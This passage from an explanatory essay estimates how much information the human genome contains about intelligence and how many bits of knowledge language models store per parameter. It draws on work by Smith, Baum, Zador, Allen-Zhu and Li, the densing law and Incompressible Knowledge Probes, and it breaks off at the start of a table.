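Smith then keeps only 2 per cent of the bottleneck, because human and chimpanzee DNA are about 98 per cent alike and he counts chimpanzees as unintelligent. That leaves 48,000 bits in the first model and 648,000 in the second, or 6 and 81 kilobytes. He allows for each estimate being up to four times too high or too low.

The 2 per cent figure is for differences in DNA letters, but Smith applies it to the equations. A change in one letter might alter several interactions or none. The chimpanzee genome study he quotes also reports that humans and chimpanzees share 96 per cent of their DNA when insertions and deletions are counted, and that only 29 per cent of their genes produce identical proteins. Smith also mentions the mouse as a possible starting point, with DNA 70 to 90 per cent like that of humans.

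| Share of the proteome counted | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, Smith's choice | 6 kilobytes | 81 kilobytes |
| 4%, including insertions and deletions | 12 kilobytes | 162 kilobytes |
| 10 to 30%, compared with a mouse | 30 to 90 kilobytes | 0.4 to 1.2 megabytes |
| 71%, the share of proteins that differ from a chimpanzee's | 213 kilobytes | 2.9 megabytes |
| 100% | 300 kilobytes | 4 megabytes |

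The 71 per cent figure overstates the difference, because the typical human protein has changed in only one place since the two species separated. But nobody knows what percentage the equations should use.

Smith checks his result by counting differences in DNA directly. Humans and chimpanzees differ by about 35 million single-letter changes and 5 million insertions and deletions. He assumes that 2 per cent of these are in functional DNA and that each takes 10 bits to describe, which gives 8 million bits. Half of the changes happened in the chimpanzee lineage, which leaves 4 million bits, and counting only the parts of genes that code for proteins leaves 2 million. The result is 250 to 500 kilobytes, several times his higher estimate. He says that allowing for the proteome bottleneck would bring the figures close together, but that correction relies on the model he is trying to check.

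Even if the percentage were exact, it would measure only what we must add to a chimpanzee to get a human, which is K(human | chimpanzee) rather than K(human). A software update may be a few kilobytes long because the computer already has the rest of the program. Likewise, a chimpanzee can already see, remember, move skilfully and learn by imitation, and human intelligence uses all of these abilities. Zador (2019) notes in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* that there is no evidence that the human brain relies on any basic principle that a mouse's brain lacks. He suspects that getting from a mouse to a human is a smaller step than getting from the AI of 2019 to a mouse.

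Someone building an intelligence without a chimpanzee to start from would therefore need closer to Smith's full 300 kilobytes to 4 megabytes, though that range also covers the body. Smith says that what counts as the blueprint is a matter of definition. He thinks that most human intelligence comes from culture, and that his 6 or 81 kilobytes describe what lets people build and maintain a culture. At his estimated learning rate of 5 bits per second, it would take a person days or months to absorb more information from reading and listening than the entire bottleneck contains.

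Smith also found that two AI programs fall between 6 and 81 kilobytes: the file of grammatical principles in a language system called PAPPI, and Hayek, a learning program modelled on an economy. He suggests their designers' ideas about intelligence may be "not too far off the mark". But length is very weak evidence for this, since a program for almost anything could be 50 kilobytes long.

### Baum's estimate

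Hayek's co-creator, the physicist Eric Baum, had estimated in *What Is Thought?* (2004) that the program in human DNA is about 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes, according to Palermo (2020), in *Book Review*. Smith repeats the calculation with updated figures. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 kinds, so a typical chain of 300 takes about 1,297 bits to specify. Some 23,000 genes therefore take about 30 million bits. Baum's method doubles this to allow for the DNA that controls when genes are active, giving 60 million bits, or 7.5 megabytes.

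Baum then estimated the bits needed to specify each protein's function instead of its exact sequence. In one experiment, about one in 10¹¹ random proteins could bind to ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. If every function is equally rare and no protein has more than one, there are about 10¹¹ possible functions, and specifying one takes about 37 bits. Doubling this for control and fine-tuning gives 1.7 million bits for all the genes. Baum's own result was over four times higher because of an arithmetic error.

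One experiment is weak evidence for an estimate covering 23,000 proteins. But the estimate depends on the logarithm of how rare a function is, so it would only double if functions were as rare as one in 10²².

Smith points out that 1.7 million is close to the 2.4 million bits from his first model. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because both methods start with the same gene count and allow about 73 bits per item, and neither measures how much information a brain needs. Baum's method gets the figure of about 73 by doubling 37, and Smith's by adding up the assumed interactions of each chemical.

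### Rules for wiring a brain

Zador compares the human genome with the brain's wiring. Listing every connection would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly 600,000 times the information in the genome, a mismatch he calls the *genomic bottleneck*. The genome of the worm *C. elegans* is large enough to list every connection, because the worm has only 302 neurons. A table of which ones connect takes at most about 90,000 bits, and the genome can hold about 200 million. The human genome has to rely on rules instead, and a rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a network of any size.

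Inherited rules can produce specific behaviour. Deer mice of different species dig different kinds of burrow, and a mouse raised by a mother of another species still digs like its biological parents. In many cases, genes provide a framework that experience fills in. The first time a young rat leaves the nest, its brain starts to map its surroundings, but the rat has to learn what those surroundings contain.

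The bottleneck may even be useful, because it favours general rules that work in new situations. Zador notes that one lungfish species has a genome over 40 times the size of ours, so the human genome could have been much larger. But Smith attributes such differences mainly to sequences that copy themselves within the genome, so the comparison doesn't show that evolution could have maintained 40 times as much useful information.

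Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues tested the idea with artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). They gave each neuron in a large network a short binary label. A much smaller "genome" network calculated the strength of the connection between two neurons from their labels, so it could generate the whole large network. The researchers trained the large network briefly on a task, trained the small one to reproduce its connections, and then used the small one to generate a new large network. They repeated this cycle hundreds of times.

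They then tested the generated network before any further training. Random guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time on both tasks in the table.

| Task | Compression | Accuracy before further training | Accuracy of a fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Sorting small photographs | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

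For the digits, a small network with fewer than 2,000 parameters generated one with 636,010 that was almost as accurate as a fully trained network. Shuffling the generated connections reduced accuracy to chance, so the small network had captured the pattern of connections and not just their typical strengths. In the video game BeamRider, performance stayed close to its best at up to about 3,500-fold compression.

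The researchers reported good results at 4.9-fold compression with a simulated running animal. Uncompressed networks often learned to make the animal tumble or slide on its back, while compressed networks made it run normally and adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by half. This supports Zador's suggestion that a bottleneck favours general solutions, but other results were mixed. Compressed knowledge from the photographs helped a network learn to read house numbers as much as copying all the original connections did, but compressed knowledge of handwritten digits slightly slowed learning about pictures of clothes.

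These ratios are far below the 600,000 that Zador's argument requires, though they may not need to match it. Shuvaev and colleagues note that doubling the number of neurons adds only one binary digit to each label, so the small network can grow much more slowly than the large one. They also mention that engineers can often delete 90 per cent of a network's connections with little loss, which suggests that many of the connections Shuvaev and colleagues compressed were unnecessary.

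A more important limitation is that the small networks stored finished skills. After their head start, the photograph networks learned no faster than networks that started from random connections. The genome also has to provide the ability to learn things our ancestors never encountered, such as algebra, and the experiments don't show how many bits that takes.

### What the cell and the world add

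DNA does nothing without a cell to read it. A forum user discussing Malmesbury's essay doubted that a lizard's DNA would grow into a lizard in a human egg and womb. *oversimplification when generalizing from dna*, by a student of cell biology, objects more generally to treating genetic information like a computer program.

The genome contains instructions for much of the machinery that reads it. But a program that grew a brain from DNA on an ordinary computer would also have to include the relevant chemistry and a description of the first cell, which is a version of the choice-of-computer problem. One participant guessed that this would add no more than 1 to 10 megabytes. An extra 10 megabytes would hardly change a bound of 775 megabytes, but it is over a hundred times Smith's 81 kilobytes. The program would also run extremely slowly.

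Another forum user argued that proteins fold in complicated ways, so the process that reads DNA must contain more complexity than the DNA. The reply was that a complicated process doesn't create a useful design by itself. If a particular arrangement takes 100 bits to specify, we would have to try about 2¹⁰⁰ random sequences to find it. For example, the brain responds to malnutrition by producing less body heat. Nothing in chemistry makes that connection more likely than a useless one, so the DNA must specify it, and a genome of limited size can hold only so many such instructions.

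The biologist PZ Myers made a different objection when the futurist Ray Kurzweil argued from the size of the genome that the brain is simpler than it seems. In Freethought Blogs' *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010), Myers compared this to counting the transistors in a computer chip to measure the information in its software. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) quotes Kurzweil's answer that the genome limits the brain's design before it interacts with its environment. That limit is enough to bound the starting program, while Myers's comparison applies to the adult brain, which also contains what it has learned.

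A short rule can produce the same enormous structure every time, so the gap between the size of the genome and the number of synapses isn't enough alone to support the inference in *Lost in translation* that much of the brain's functional architecture can't be the same in everyone. In *Constructive connectomics*, for example, growing nerve fibres follow chemical gradients that dividing cells leave behind. A simple list of a mouse brain's connections would take about 10 terabytes, but instructions for growing them could be much shorter.

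### How hard the program was to find

A short program can still take an immense search to find. Baum estimated that evolution tried about 10³⁵ creatures on the way to humans. An exhaustive search with that many trials would cover only programs up to about 116 bits long. Smith's estimate for all life on Earth, excluding viruses, is at least 2.8 × 10⁴², which would extend the search only to about 141 bits.

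Evolution found a much longer program than a blind search could have because it kept partial successes and built on them. It also reused parts that already worked, such as a gene that in effect means "build an eye here". Baum calculated that if a search could find the best program of n bits in n⁴ trials, a program of 80 million bits would take about 4 × 10³¹ trials, which evolution could have carried out. The n⁴ is only an illustration, since nobody knows how the number of trials grows with the program's length.

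Baum argues that most of the learning behind human intelligence took place during evolution, and that its results are in our DNA. He thinks children learn to speak so quickly because they mostly have to attach words to abilities they already have. Palermo concludes that building a general intelligence will probably also take an enormous search. But engineers have some advantages over evolution. The training method that Shuvaev and colleagues used calculates which way to adjust each parameter, while evolution depends on a useful mutation occurring and its carriers reproducing.

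## How many bits of knowledge do language models hold?

A language model starts training with random parameters, so almost everything it knows comes from its training text. Because researchers can choose that text, they can train a model on made-up facts that contain a known number of bits and calculate how many of those bits it has learned, which nobody can do with a lifetime of human memories. The two capacity estimates given earlier, 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter, both come from tests of this kind.

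### Measuring knowledge from errors

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) used biographies of up to 20 million invented people. A program picked each person's details at random from fixed lists.

| Detail | Possibilities | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| City of birth | 200 | 7.64 |
| Degree subject | 100 | 6.64 |
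| Gender | 2 | 1.00 |
| All six | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ | 47.59 |

Each person's details, apart from the name, therefore contain about 47.6 bits of information. The program wrote these details in English, with 50 possible wordings for each, so the same facts appeared in many different sentences in a model's training data.

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. If it gives the right answer a probability of p, someone who has the model still needs log₂(1/p) bits to be told the answer. A person who knows nothing needs 7.64 bits to be told someone's city of birth. If the model gives the right city a probability of one half, only 1 bit is missing, so the model has learned 6.64 bits. If it gives the city a probability of 1 in 200, it has learned nothing. Adding this up over N people gives

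bits learned = N × (47.6 − average number of bits still missing per person),

plus a similar term for the names. The calculation ignores words such as "was born in", which contain no facts about the person.

The details can't be compressed, so whatever the model saves must be stored in its parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the result is a lower bound on the information in the parameters, averaged over all the sets of biographies the program might have produced. The bound can fail for one particular set, because a designer could write that set into the model's code and leave the parameters empty.

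### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters, showing them each fact 1,000 times. The best models held slightly more than 2 bits per parameter, and none held more than 2.3. If the biographies contained no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the models learned almost all of them. The result was much the same for deep and shallow networks, and for facts with long and short answers. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with models of up to 40 million parameters and also found about 2 bits per parameter.

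Models trained on only 100 exposures to each fact held about 1 bit per parameter. An exposure is one appearance of a fact in any wording, so one pass through a large collection of web pages could expose a model to the capital of the United States a million times. Rare facts get far fewer exposures, and by this measure a fact that appears 100 times takes up twice as many parameters as one that appears 1,000 times.

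To store 10 million of the invented people, a model needs 47.6 bits for each person's details and about 4 bits for each name, because there are 160 million possible names, or 16 per person. The total is about 516 million bits, or 65 megabytes. At 2 bits per parameter, this takes about 258 million parameters, roughly the size of the model that Allen-Zhu and Li trained on 10 million people. Training that model took eight and a half days on 64 processors. With 100 exposures instead of 1,000, about 516 million parameters would be needed. Storing the same six details for all 8 billion people alive today, without their names, would take about 190 billion parameters at 2 bits per parameter.

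### What changes the figure

Engineers often shrink a model by *quantization*, which rounds each parameter to one of fewer values. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding 16-bit parameters to 8 bits had almost no effect on how much knowledge their models held. The models still held about 2 bits per parameter, a quarter of the theoretical maximum for 8-bit parameters. Rounding to 4 bits reduced this to about 0.7 bits per parameter. Holding the same knowledge therefore takes more space with 4-bit parameters than with 8-bit ones. For 14 billion bits of knowledge, it takes 10 gigabytes instead of 7.

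Training a model at low precision from the start works much better. *Linger and Lose* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) compared the two approaches on the same kind of biographies. The table shows bits of knowledge per parameter for models with about 27 million parameters. In the last column, the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) stayed high until the final tenth of training.

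| Precision of each parameter | Rounded after training | Trained at that precision | Trained with a late drop in learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | no rounding | 1.72 | 1.64 |
| 8 bits | 1.67 to 1.71 | 1.59 | 1.68 |
| 4 bits | 0.12 to 0.17 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| 3 bits | 0 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| three possible values (1.58 bits) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

For the same file size, the best 4-bit models held nearly three times as much as the 16-bit ones.

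The lowest figures may exaggerate the loss. Some of the three-valued models learned many facts and then seemed to forget most of them later in training. Paudel and Sheshappanavar found that the whole change was in the month of birth, which these models had never learned to predict. The models had become extremely confident about wrong months, and this calculation penalizes confident errors heavily. Their other answers had not changed, and a different way of counting the bits showed no drop. The researchers leave open how much knowledge the models had actually lost.

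A *mixture-of-experts* model contains many alternative blocks of parameters but uses only a few of them for each token, so it needs less computation to run. Allen-Zhu and Li tested a design with 32 experts per layer that used under 9 per cent of its parameters at a time. Counting all its parameters, it held only 1.3 times less knowledge per parameter than an ordinary model. Knowledge therefore depends much more on how many parameters a model stores than on how many it uses at once. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found a hint of the same pattern in small models after severe quantization. Many could still write rare words but could no longer define them, while two mixture-of-experts models were less affected.

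Useless text can reduce what a model learns more than any of these design choices. In another of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, one-eighth of the training text consisted of useful biographies, and the rest described 100 million other people who each appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the model held one-twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without the extra text. The variety of the extra text caused the loss, since extra text that repeated facts about the same 1,000 people had no effect. Putting a special marker at the start of every useful biography reduced the loss from 20-fold to twofold. The address of a reliable website could serve as such a marker in real training data.

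### Could a small model hold Wikipedia?

Allen-Zhu and Li infer from their measurements that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they believe is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. They count 4.5 billion words in Wikipedia and guess that the textbooks contain at most 16 billion, allowing for 100,000 books of 160,000 words each. They don't explain why they believe these 20.5 billion words contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge.

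The paper's guess works out to less than 0.7 bits per word. Its sample biography has 54 words and about 48 bits, or 0.9 bits per word, even though it is padded with phrases such as "received mentorship and guidance from faculty members". At that rate, Wikipedia and the textbooks would contain about 18 billion bits, and a model would need 9 billion parameters to store them. Real books repeat one another much more than the invented biographies do, which would lower the figure. But they also contain explanations and arguments that don't break down into a name, an attribute and a value, and nobody knows how many bits to allow for those.

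The size of the exact text is an upper limit on the knowledge it contains. At about six characters per word and 1 bit per character, 20.5 billion words contain about 120 billion bits, which would fill 60 billion parameters at 2 bits each. If knowing a book means being able to recite it, the claimed 7 billion parameters could be too few by a factor of up to nine. To reach 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model would also need something like 1,000 exposures to every fact and little useless text in its training data.

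### Random strings

Morris and colleagues got the higher figure by training models on strings of 64 tokens. Each token was chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities, so it held 11 bits, and each string held 704. The most a model could memorise was roughly proportional to its number of parameters. They measured this capacity in models with up to about 20 million parameters, and used models with up to 1.5 billion mainly to test a related prediction about how easily an outsider could tell which texts a model had trained on.

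Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the added bits stored no extra information. Longer training also increased the amount stored. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) repeated the experiment with a model of 2.2 million parameters, which stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 training steps and 3.95 after 256,000. They also trained adapters, small sets of extra parameters that engineers add to a finished model. These stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per parameter, depending on their size and position in the network. All such figures are lower bounds on capacity, because a better training method might increase the amount stored.

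With real text, it is harder to tell what a model has memorised. A model that correctly completes "2¹⁰⁰ =" may have stored the answer or worked it out. Morris and colleagues separate the two with a reference model, which stands for what anyone could predict from general patterns in the language. The amount memorised about a text x is

K(x | reference) − K(x | reference and trained model).

If the reference model can already predict the text, the trained model's success in predicting it counts as generalisation, not memorisation. The measure replaces K with the number of bits each model needs to encode the text.

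As researchers added more web text to the training data, models memorised it until their capacity was full. After that, the amount memorised about each passage fell, and the models began to do better on text they had never seen. The researchers suggest that a model without space to store each passage separately has to find patterns that passages share.

The largest models are far past that point. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold about 29 billion bits, or less than 0.002 bits per training token. It may still have memorized some passages, especially those that appeared many times, but it can't have stored more than a tiny part of its training text word for word.

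### Why the two figures differ

Part of the difference comes from what each test counts. Every token of a random string is information, and any improvement in predicting it counts toward the model's total. A biography is mostly ordinary English, and a model has to use some of its parameters to handle the many wordings. It also has to connect each fact to a name, so it can produce the fact in a new sentence.

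The need to learn English is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) used facts with no English in them and up to 40,000 exposures, and still found only slightly more than 2 bits per parameter. Looking up one exact answer from a name may be a less efficient use of a network than continuing a string, but none of these experiments isolates the cause.

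The figure of 2 bits per parameter is better for estimating how many facts a model can answer questions about. The higher figure is closer to a measure of storage capacity. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* treats 2 to 4 bits per parameter as the plausible range.

### The smallest model that remembers everything

Basareh and colleagues chose a set of facts and looked for the smallest model that could learn every one. Researchers usually do the reverse, choosing a model and measuring how much it learns. The facts were random triples of a subject, a relation and an object. The models were transformers, the type of network behind almost all current language models, but had only one layer. They varied in *width*, which is how many numbers the network uses to represent each token. For each set of facts, the team also searched for the best training settings, much more thoroughly than earlier studies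 had.

The width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts N:

width ≈ 2.76 × ln(N + 81) − 10.1.

Doubling a large set of facts therefore adds only about 2 to the width. The number of parameters in the body of the network grows with the square of the width, so it also rises very slowly as facts are added. For 49,920 facts, the body needed only 4,617 parameters, which works out to about 150 bits of facts per parameter. From this, Basareh and colleagues suggest that language models may be able to hold much more than earlier estimates implied.

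But a transformer also has a table outside its body, with a row of parameters for every token in its vocabulary. Here every person, place or thing in the facts had its own token, so the table grew almost in proportion to the number of facts.

| Facts | Smallest width | Parameters in the body | Parameters in the table | Bits per parameter, counting both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3.3 | 183 | 60 | 0.72 |
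| 1,560 | 10.3 | 1,435 | 5,400 | 2.06 |
| 6,240 | 14.3 | 2,680 | 29,800 | 2.11 |
| 49,920 | 19 | 4,617 | 316,200 | 2.18 |

When every parameter is counted, capacity levels off at about 2.2 bits per parameter. Even a very different mix of facts makes little difference. In one test, the researchers kept the number of facts at 9,216 but cut the vocabulary to a forty-eighth of its size, which left the table with far fewer rows. The smallest width needed then rose from 6 to 45. By those numbers, the total is about 2.2 bits per parameter with the large vocabulary and 1.8 with the small one. The new result changes where in a network the facts seem to need space, but it gives no reason to expect a much higher total.

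Theory also gives a reason to be careful about counting parameters alone. Basareh and colleagues cite a proof by Kajitsuka and Sato that a transformer can memorise N facts with a number of parameters that grows roughly as the square root of N. By that rule, a million random yes-or-no facts might need only a few thousand parameters. But those facts take a million bits of memory however the model stores them, so each parameter would have to hold hundreds of bits, and using fewer parameters would save no memory.

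More importantly, with the full search over training settings, models needed less width for facts that follow rules than for random ones. This was true for rules such as "if A is B's sibling, B is A's sibling", and also when some of the facts followed from two others, as "grandmother" follows from "mother" and "parent". When the researchers tuned only two settings, as many earlier studies had, models needed the same width for sibling-like facts as for random ones.

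### All of Wikidata

In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models of several sizes and found the largest set of facts for which each could give at least 95 per cent of the answers exactly. The number of facts grew in proportion to the size of the model. They then estimated what it would take to memorise all of Wikidata, a free database that by their count holds about 15 billion facts, stored as triples. Extrapolating from their results, they estimated that a model would need about a trillion parameters, excluding token embeddings, to do this in 100 passes through the data.

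A trillion parameters for Wikidata is about 67 per fact. If an answer takes 20 bits on average, the model stores only 0.3 bits per parameter, far below the 2 bits per parameter found with the biographies. At 2 bits, Wikidata would fit in about 150 billion parameters. One reason for the gap is that 100 passes over the data were too few, since Lu and colleagues found that models kept improving until about 1,000. Basareh and colleagues also criticise the earlier study for its limited tuning. Its largest model had about 300 million parameters outside the embedding table, so the estimate extrapolates to a model more than 3,000 times larger. The trillion is better read as the number of parameters needed to memorise Wikidata with one fairly ordinary training method than as the space its facts require.

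The method was also wasteful in a way that bits per parameter don't measure. Lu and colleagues taught a model to name a company's legal representative, and to name the company given the representative. Learning both directions was as hard as learning two unrelated sets of facts. Facts that could be derived from others, such as the difference between two companies' longitudes, were also as hard to learn as unrelated ones. The model did save space when two facts about the same company were closely related, such as its type and the code for that type. These results fit those that Basareh and colleagues got with limited tuning, so better training might remove some of the waste, though the two studies used different models and facts.

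A plain list of 15 billion facts at 50 to 60 bits each would take about 100 gigabytes. A trillion parameters at 16 bits each take 2 terabytes.

### Facts that a model holds but can't recall

A count of stored bits includes facts the model can't produce when asked. Allen-Zhu and Li describe an extreme case in which every biography always appears in the same sentences. A model can complete those sentences correctly and still answer almost no questions about the people in them, even after training on questions about other people. When the wording varied, models could use nearly all the knowledge to answer questions.

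Ordinary language models have a milder version of this problem. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested whether models had encoded particular facts and whether they could recall them. The models failed to recall 25 to 33 per cent of facts unless they first worked through the question at length. They had often encoded rare facts but couldn't recall them. Some models could also recognise the answer to a reversed question but not produce it. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports cases where a model ranked the right answer above every wrong one but didn't produce it once in 1,000 attempts.

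A model can therefore store facts that it fails to recall, so a quiz can underestimate what it has stored and a count of bits can overestimate what it can use. Only facts that the system can recall within the time limit t count toward N(G, q, t), the knowledge needed to reach a goal. A model that fails to recall a quarter of its stored facts would need about a third more parameters to answer as many questions as one that recalls them all.

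### Skills have no agreed unit

The biographies and random strings were designed so that a model could only memorise them. That makes the bits easy to count, but the count leaves out the ability to translate, write a program or follow an argument. Zhu and colleagues measured both fact storage and arithmetic in networks that run the same layers several times before answering, which adds computing time but no parameters. Running the layers four times left the capacity for facts at about 2 bits per parameter. But on arithmetic problems with up to 24 operations, a three-layer network went from 11 per cent of answers correct to 92 per cent. An ordinary network with twelve layers got 35 per cent.

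It isn't clear how many bits the better network has gained. The rules of arithmetic fit in a program of a few thousand bits, and both networks saw the same kind of examples. We could measure the length of the shortest program with the same skill, the number of parameters the network uses for that skill, or the epiplexity of the examples, and each would give a different answer.

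## Can a system reason well without storing the facts?

The rules of arithmetic take up far less memory than a list of the world's companies. A system could save memory by storing the rules and looking up the companies when it needs them. The amount it has to store might then be small and bounded, even if the number of facts is unlimited.

### The cognitive core

Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, said in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that a language model learns both facts and general methods of solving problems from the internet, and that he thinks the two are unrelated. He would like to remove most of the facts and keep the methods, which he calls the *cognitive core*. He guesses that a very good core could have about a billion parameters. He thinks that in 20 years people could have a productive conversation with a model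 of that size, which would detect when it lacked a fact and look it up.

Karpathy's main reason is the poor quality of the training text. A random document from a training set is mostly junk, such as strings of stock symbols, and a model has to be very large to compress it all, which is mostly memorising. He also thinks too much memory does harm. People are bad at memorising, which forces them to look for general patterns, while models rely on what they have memorised and do badly in situations unlike anything on the internet.

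Patel asked why the core should need as many as a billion parameters, when a 20-billion-parameter model already outperformed the original GPT-4, which he said had over a trillion. Karpathy offered no calculation, but he felt that anything interesting should take at least a billion parameters. He added that a model needs some basic knowledge, because it can't think if it has to look everything up.

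At 2 bits per parameter, a billion-parameter model could store 2 billion bits of facts if it used every parameter for that. This is about twice Landauer's estimate of what an adult remembers, so Karpathy's core could store as much as a person does, though far less than today's largest models.

Looked-up text also has an advantage over memorised text. Karpathy calls what a model learned in training a "hazy recollection", and likens text in its prompt to working memory. Patel compared the two for a 70-billion-parameter model. It has 0.07 bits of parameters for each training token but uses 320 kilobytes of working memory for each prompt token, a 35-million-fold difference. But these figures measure storage capacity, not information. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, however much memory the model uses to process it. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can hold about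 0.017 bits per training token, so the difference in information is at most about a thousandfold.

### Content or architecture

The economist Robin Hanson thinks intelligence depends mostly on what a system knows. In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), he argued that future superintelligences would owe their abilities mainly to "vast mental content" and computing resources, with new general designs as minor additions. He pointed to Watson, the IBM system that beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, as a success that owed little to new architecture. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thinks intelligence consists of many tools, most of them fairly specific. He expects it to improve through many small changes, as living things and industries do, rather than reduce to a few simple principles, as academic subjects often do. If he is right, a system without its stored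 content would lose most of its intelligence.

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) replied with the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. It learned without human games or hand-made features. After three days of playing against itself it was superhuman, and it became the strongest version of AlphaGo. It improved by doing without the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries. Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed system, in which a program can generate all the experience it needs. A defender of Hanson could still say that the real world contains many facts that are slow to learn by any method. Yudkowsky wanted people who believed this to say so openly and watch for evidence against it.

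Hanson answered that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple general tool, like the standard methods for sorting a list or fitting a line to data. Most software solves problems by combining many such tools in complicated ways, and he expected human-level AI to do the same. One participant in the discussion suggested, as a test, that Hanson's view would become less plausible if AI systems kept gaining ability for many years without becoming more complex.

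Language models have given each side some support. In a comment on a repost of Yudkowsky's piece, Daniel Kokotajlo noted that GPT-2 and GPT-3 had also beaten specialised algorithms with a very simple design and a lot of computing. But the models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, as Hanson would expect. Much of the dispute disappears if we separate the starting program, which has stayed short, from the large body of knowledge it acquires. Karpathy and Hanson would still disagree about how much of that knowledge is facts a system could look up.

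### The densing law

If most of a large model is memorised text that it doesn't need for reasoning, it should be possible to build much smaller models that reason equally well. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured how quickly this is happening. They define a model's *capability density* as

density = (parameters a reference model would need for the same score) / (parameters the model has).

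A 3-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. To find the reference sizes, the researchers trained six small models of 5 million to 800 million parameters and measured how prediction error fell with size. They then used larger published models to estimate the test score to expect at each level of error. Combining the two steps gives the reference size for any score, assuming a trillion tokens of training text.

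They applied this to 29 open models and five tests covering exam questions, logic, mathematics and programming. The highest density among the models doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, a 2.4-billion-parameter model from February 2024 matched a 7-billion-parameter one from September 2023. A later version of the study covered 51 models released up to April 2025 and found a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

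At that rate, a billion-parameter model would match the ability of a trillion-parameter model after ten doublings, or about three years. Three years later a million parameters would be enough, and eventually less than one, so the trend has to stop at some point, which the law does not predict. The densities of the larger models are also uncertain, because they are extrapolated from reference models with fewer than a billion parameters.

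Karpathy expects his core to come from *distillation*, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Xiao and colleagues found that distilling or trimming existing models usually produced small models with lower density than the originals, so shrinking a good model does not yet reliably produce a good core.

### Testing for obscure facts

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, April 2026, later revised) uses 1,400 questions to test whether facts are also becoming denser. The database Wikidata was the source for 557 of them, many of which asked when a university or town was founded or a bridge was built. Another 345 asked for a computer scientist's field and one example of their work. The AI model GPT-5 wrote 401, and the rest were added to balance the easier levels.

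Li chose incompressible questions, leaving out any whose answer a model could calculate or infer from a rule. Someone who knows only that a university is less than about 500 years old still needs about 9 bits of information to identify the year it was founded, and can't get them by reasoning.

He sorted the questions into seven tiers of obscurity using an ordered series of six models. Each question went into the tier of the first model that answered it correctly, and the questions that all six got wrong went into the seventh tier.

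| Tier | Model that defines it | Parameters | Points gained in this tier when a model is ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.5 billion | 7.2 |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6 billion | 14.4 |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | 32 billion | 27.5 |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | 235 billion | 29.7 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 22.4 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | undisclosed | 7.7 |
| 7 | none | – | 2.2 |

The last column comes from 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. A model's overall score is the average of its seven tier scores, after Li removed 89 faulty or ambiguous questions. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 15.9 percentage points to the score, and size accounts for 91 per cent of the variation in scores. On the fitted line, a billion-parameter model would score about 24 per cent and a trillion-parameter model about 72 per cent. The line also gives a rough estimate of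 a model's size from its score, with a 90 per cent range of about threefold in either direction.

For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters was a better predictor of scores (R² = 0.67) than the number in use at one time (R² = 0.41). Allen-Zhu and Li's earlier experiments with invented biographies also suggested that the total matters more.

### Do newer models hold more facts per parameter?

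Li then added the release date to the calculation:

score = b₀ + b₁ log₁₀(parameters) + b₂ × months.

Here b₂ is the monthly gain in score among models of the same size. In this fit, doubling a model's size adds about 0.045 to its score. If the density of facts doubled every 3.5 months, newer models would gain the same 0.045 every 3.5 months without getting larger, so b₂ would be 0.0129, or about 15 percentage points a year. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the measured b₂ was 0.0013, or 1.6 points a year. Its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.0004 to 0.0033, so the gain could be zero.

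This is strong evidence that the densing law doesn't apply to obscure facts, but it doesn't show that the number of facts per parameter is constant. At the top of the interval, that number would double about every 14 months. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the densing law describes the best model at each date, while Li's calculation averages over all of them.

Scores on other tests show a similar division. Li collected published results and calculated how much models of a fixed size had improved.

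| Test | Models | R² with size | Yearly gain at the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
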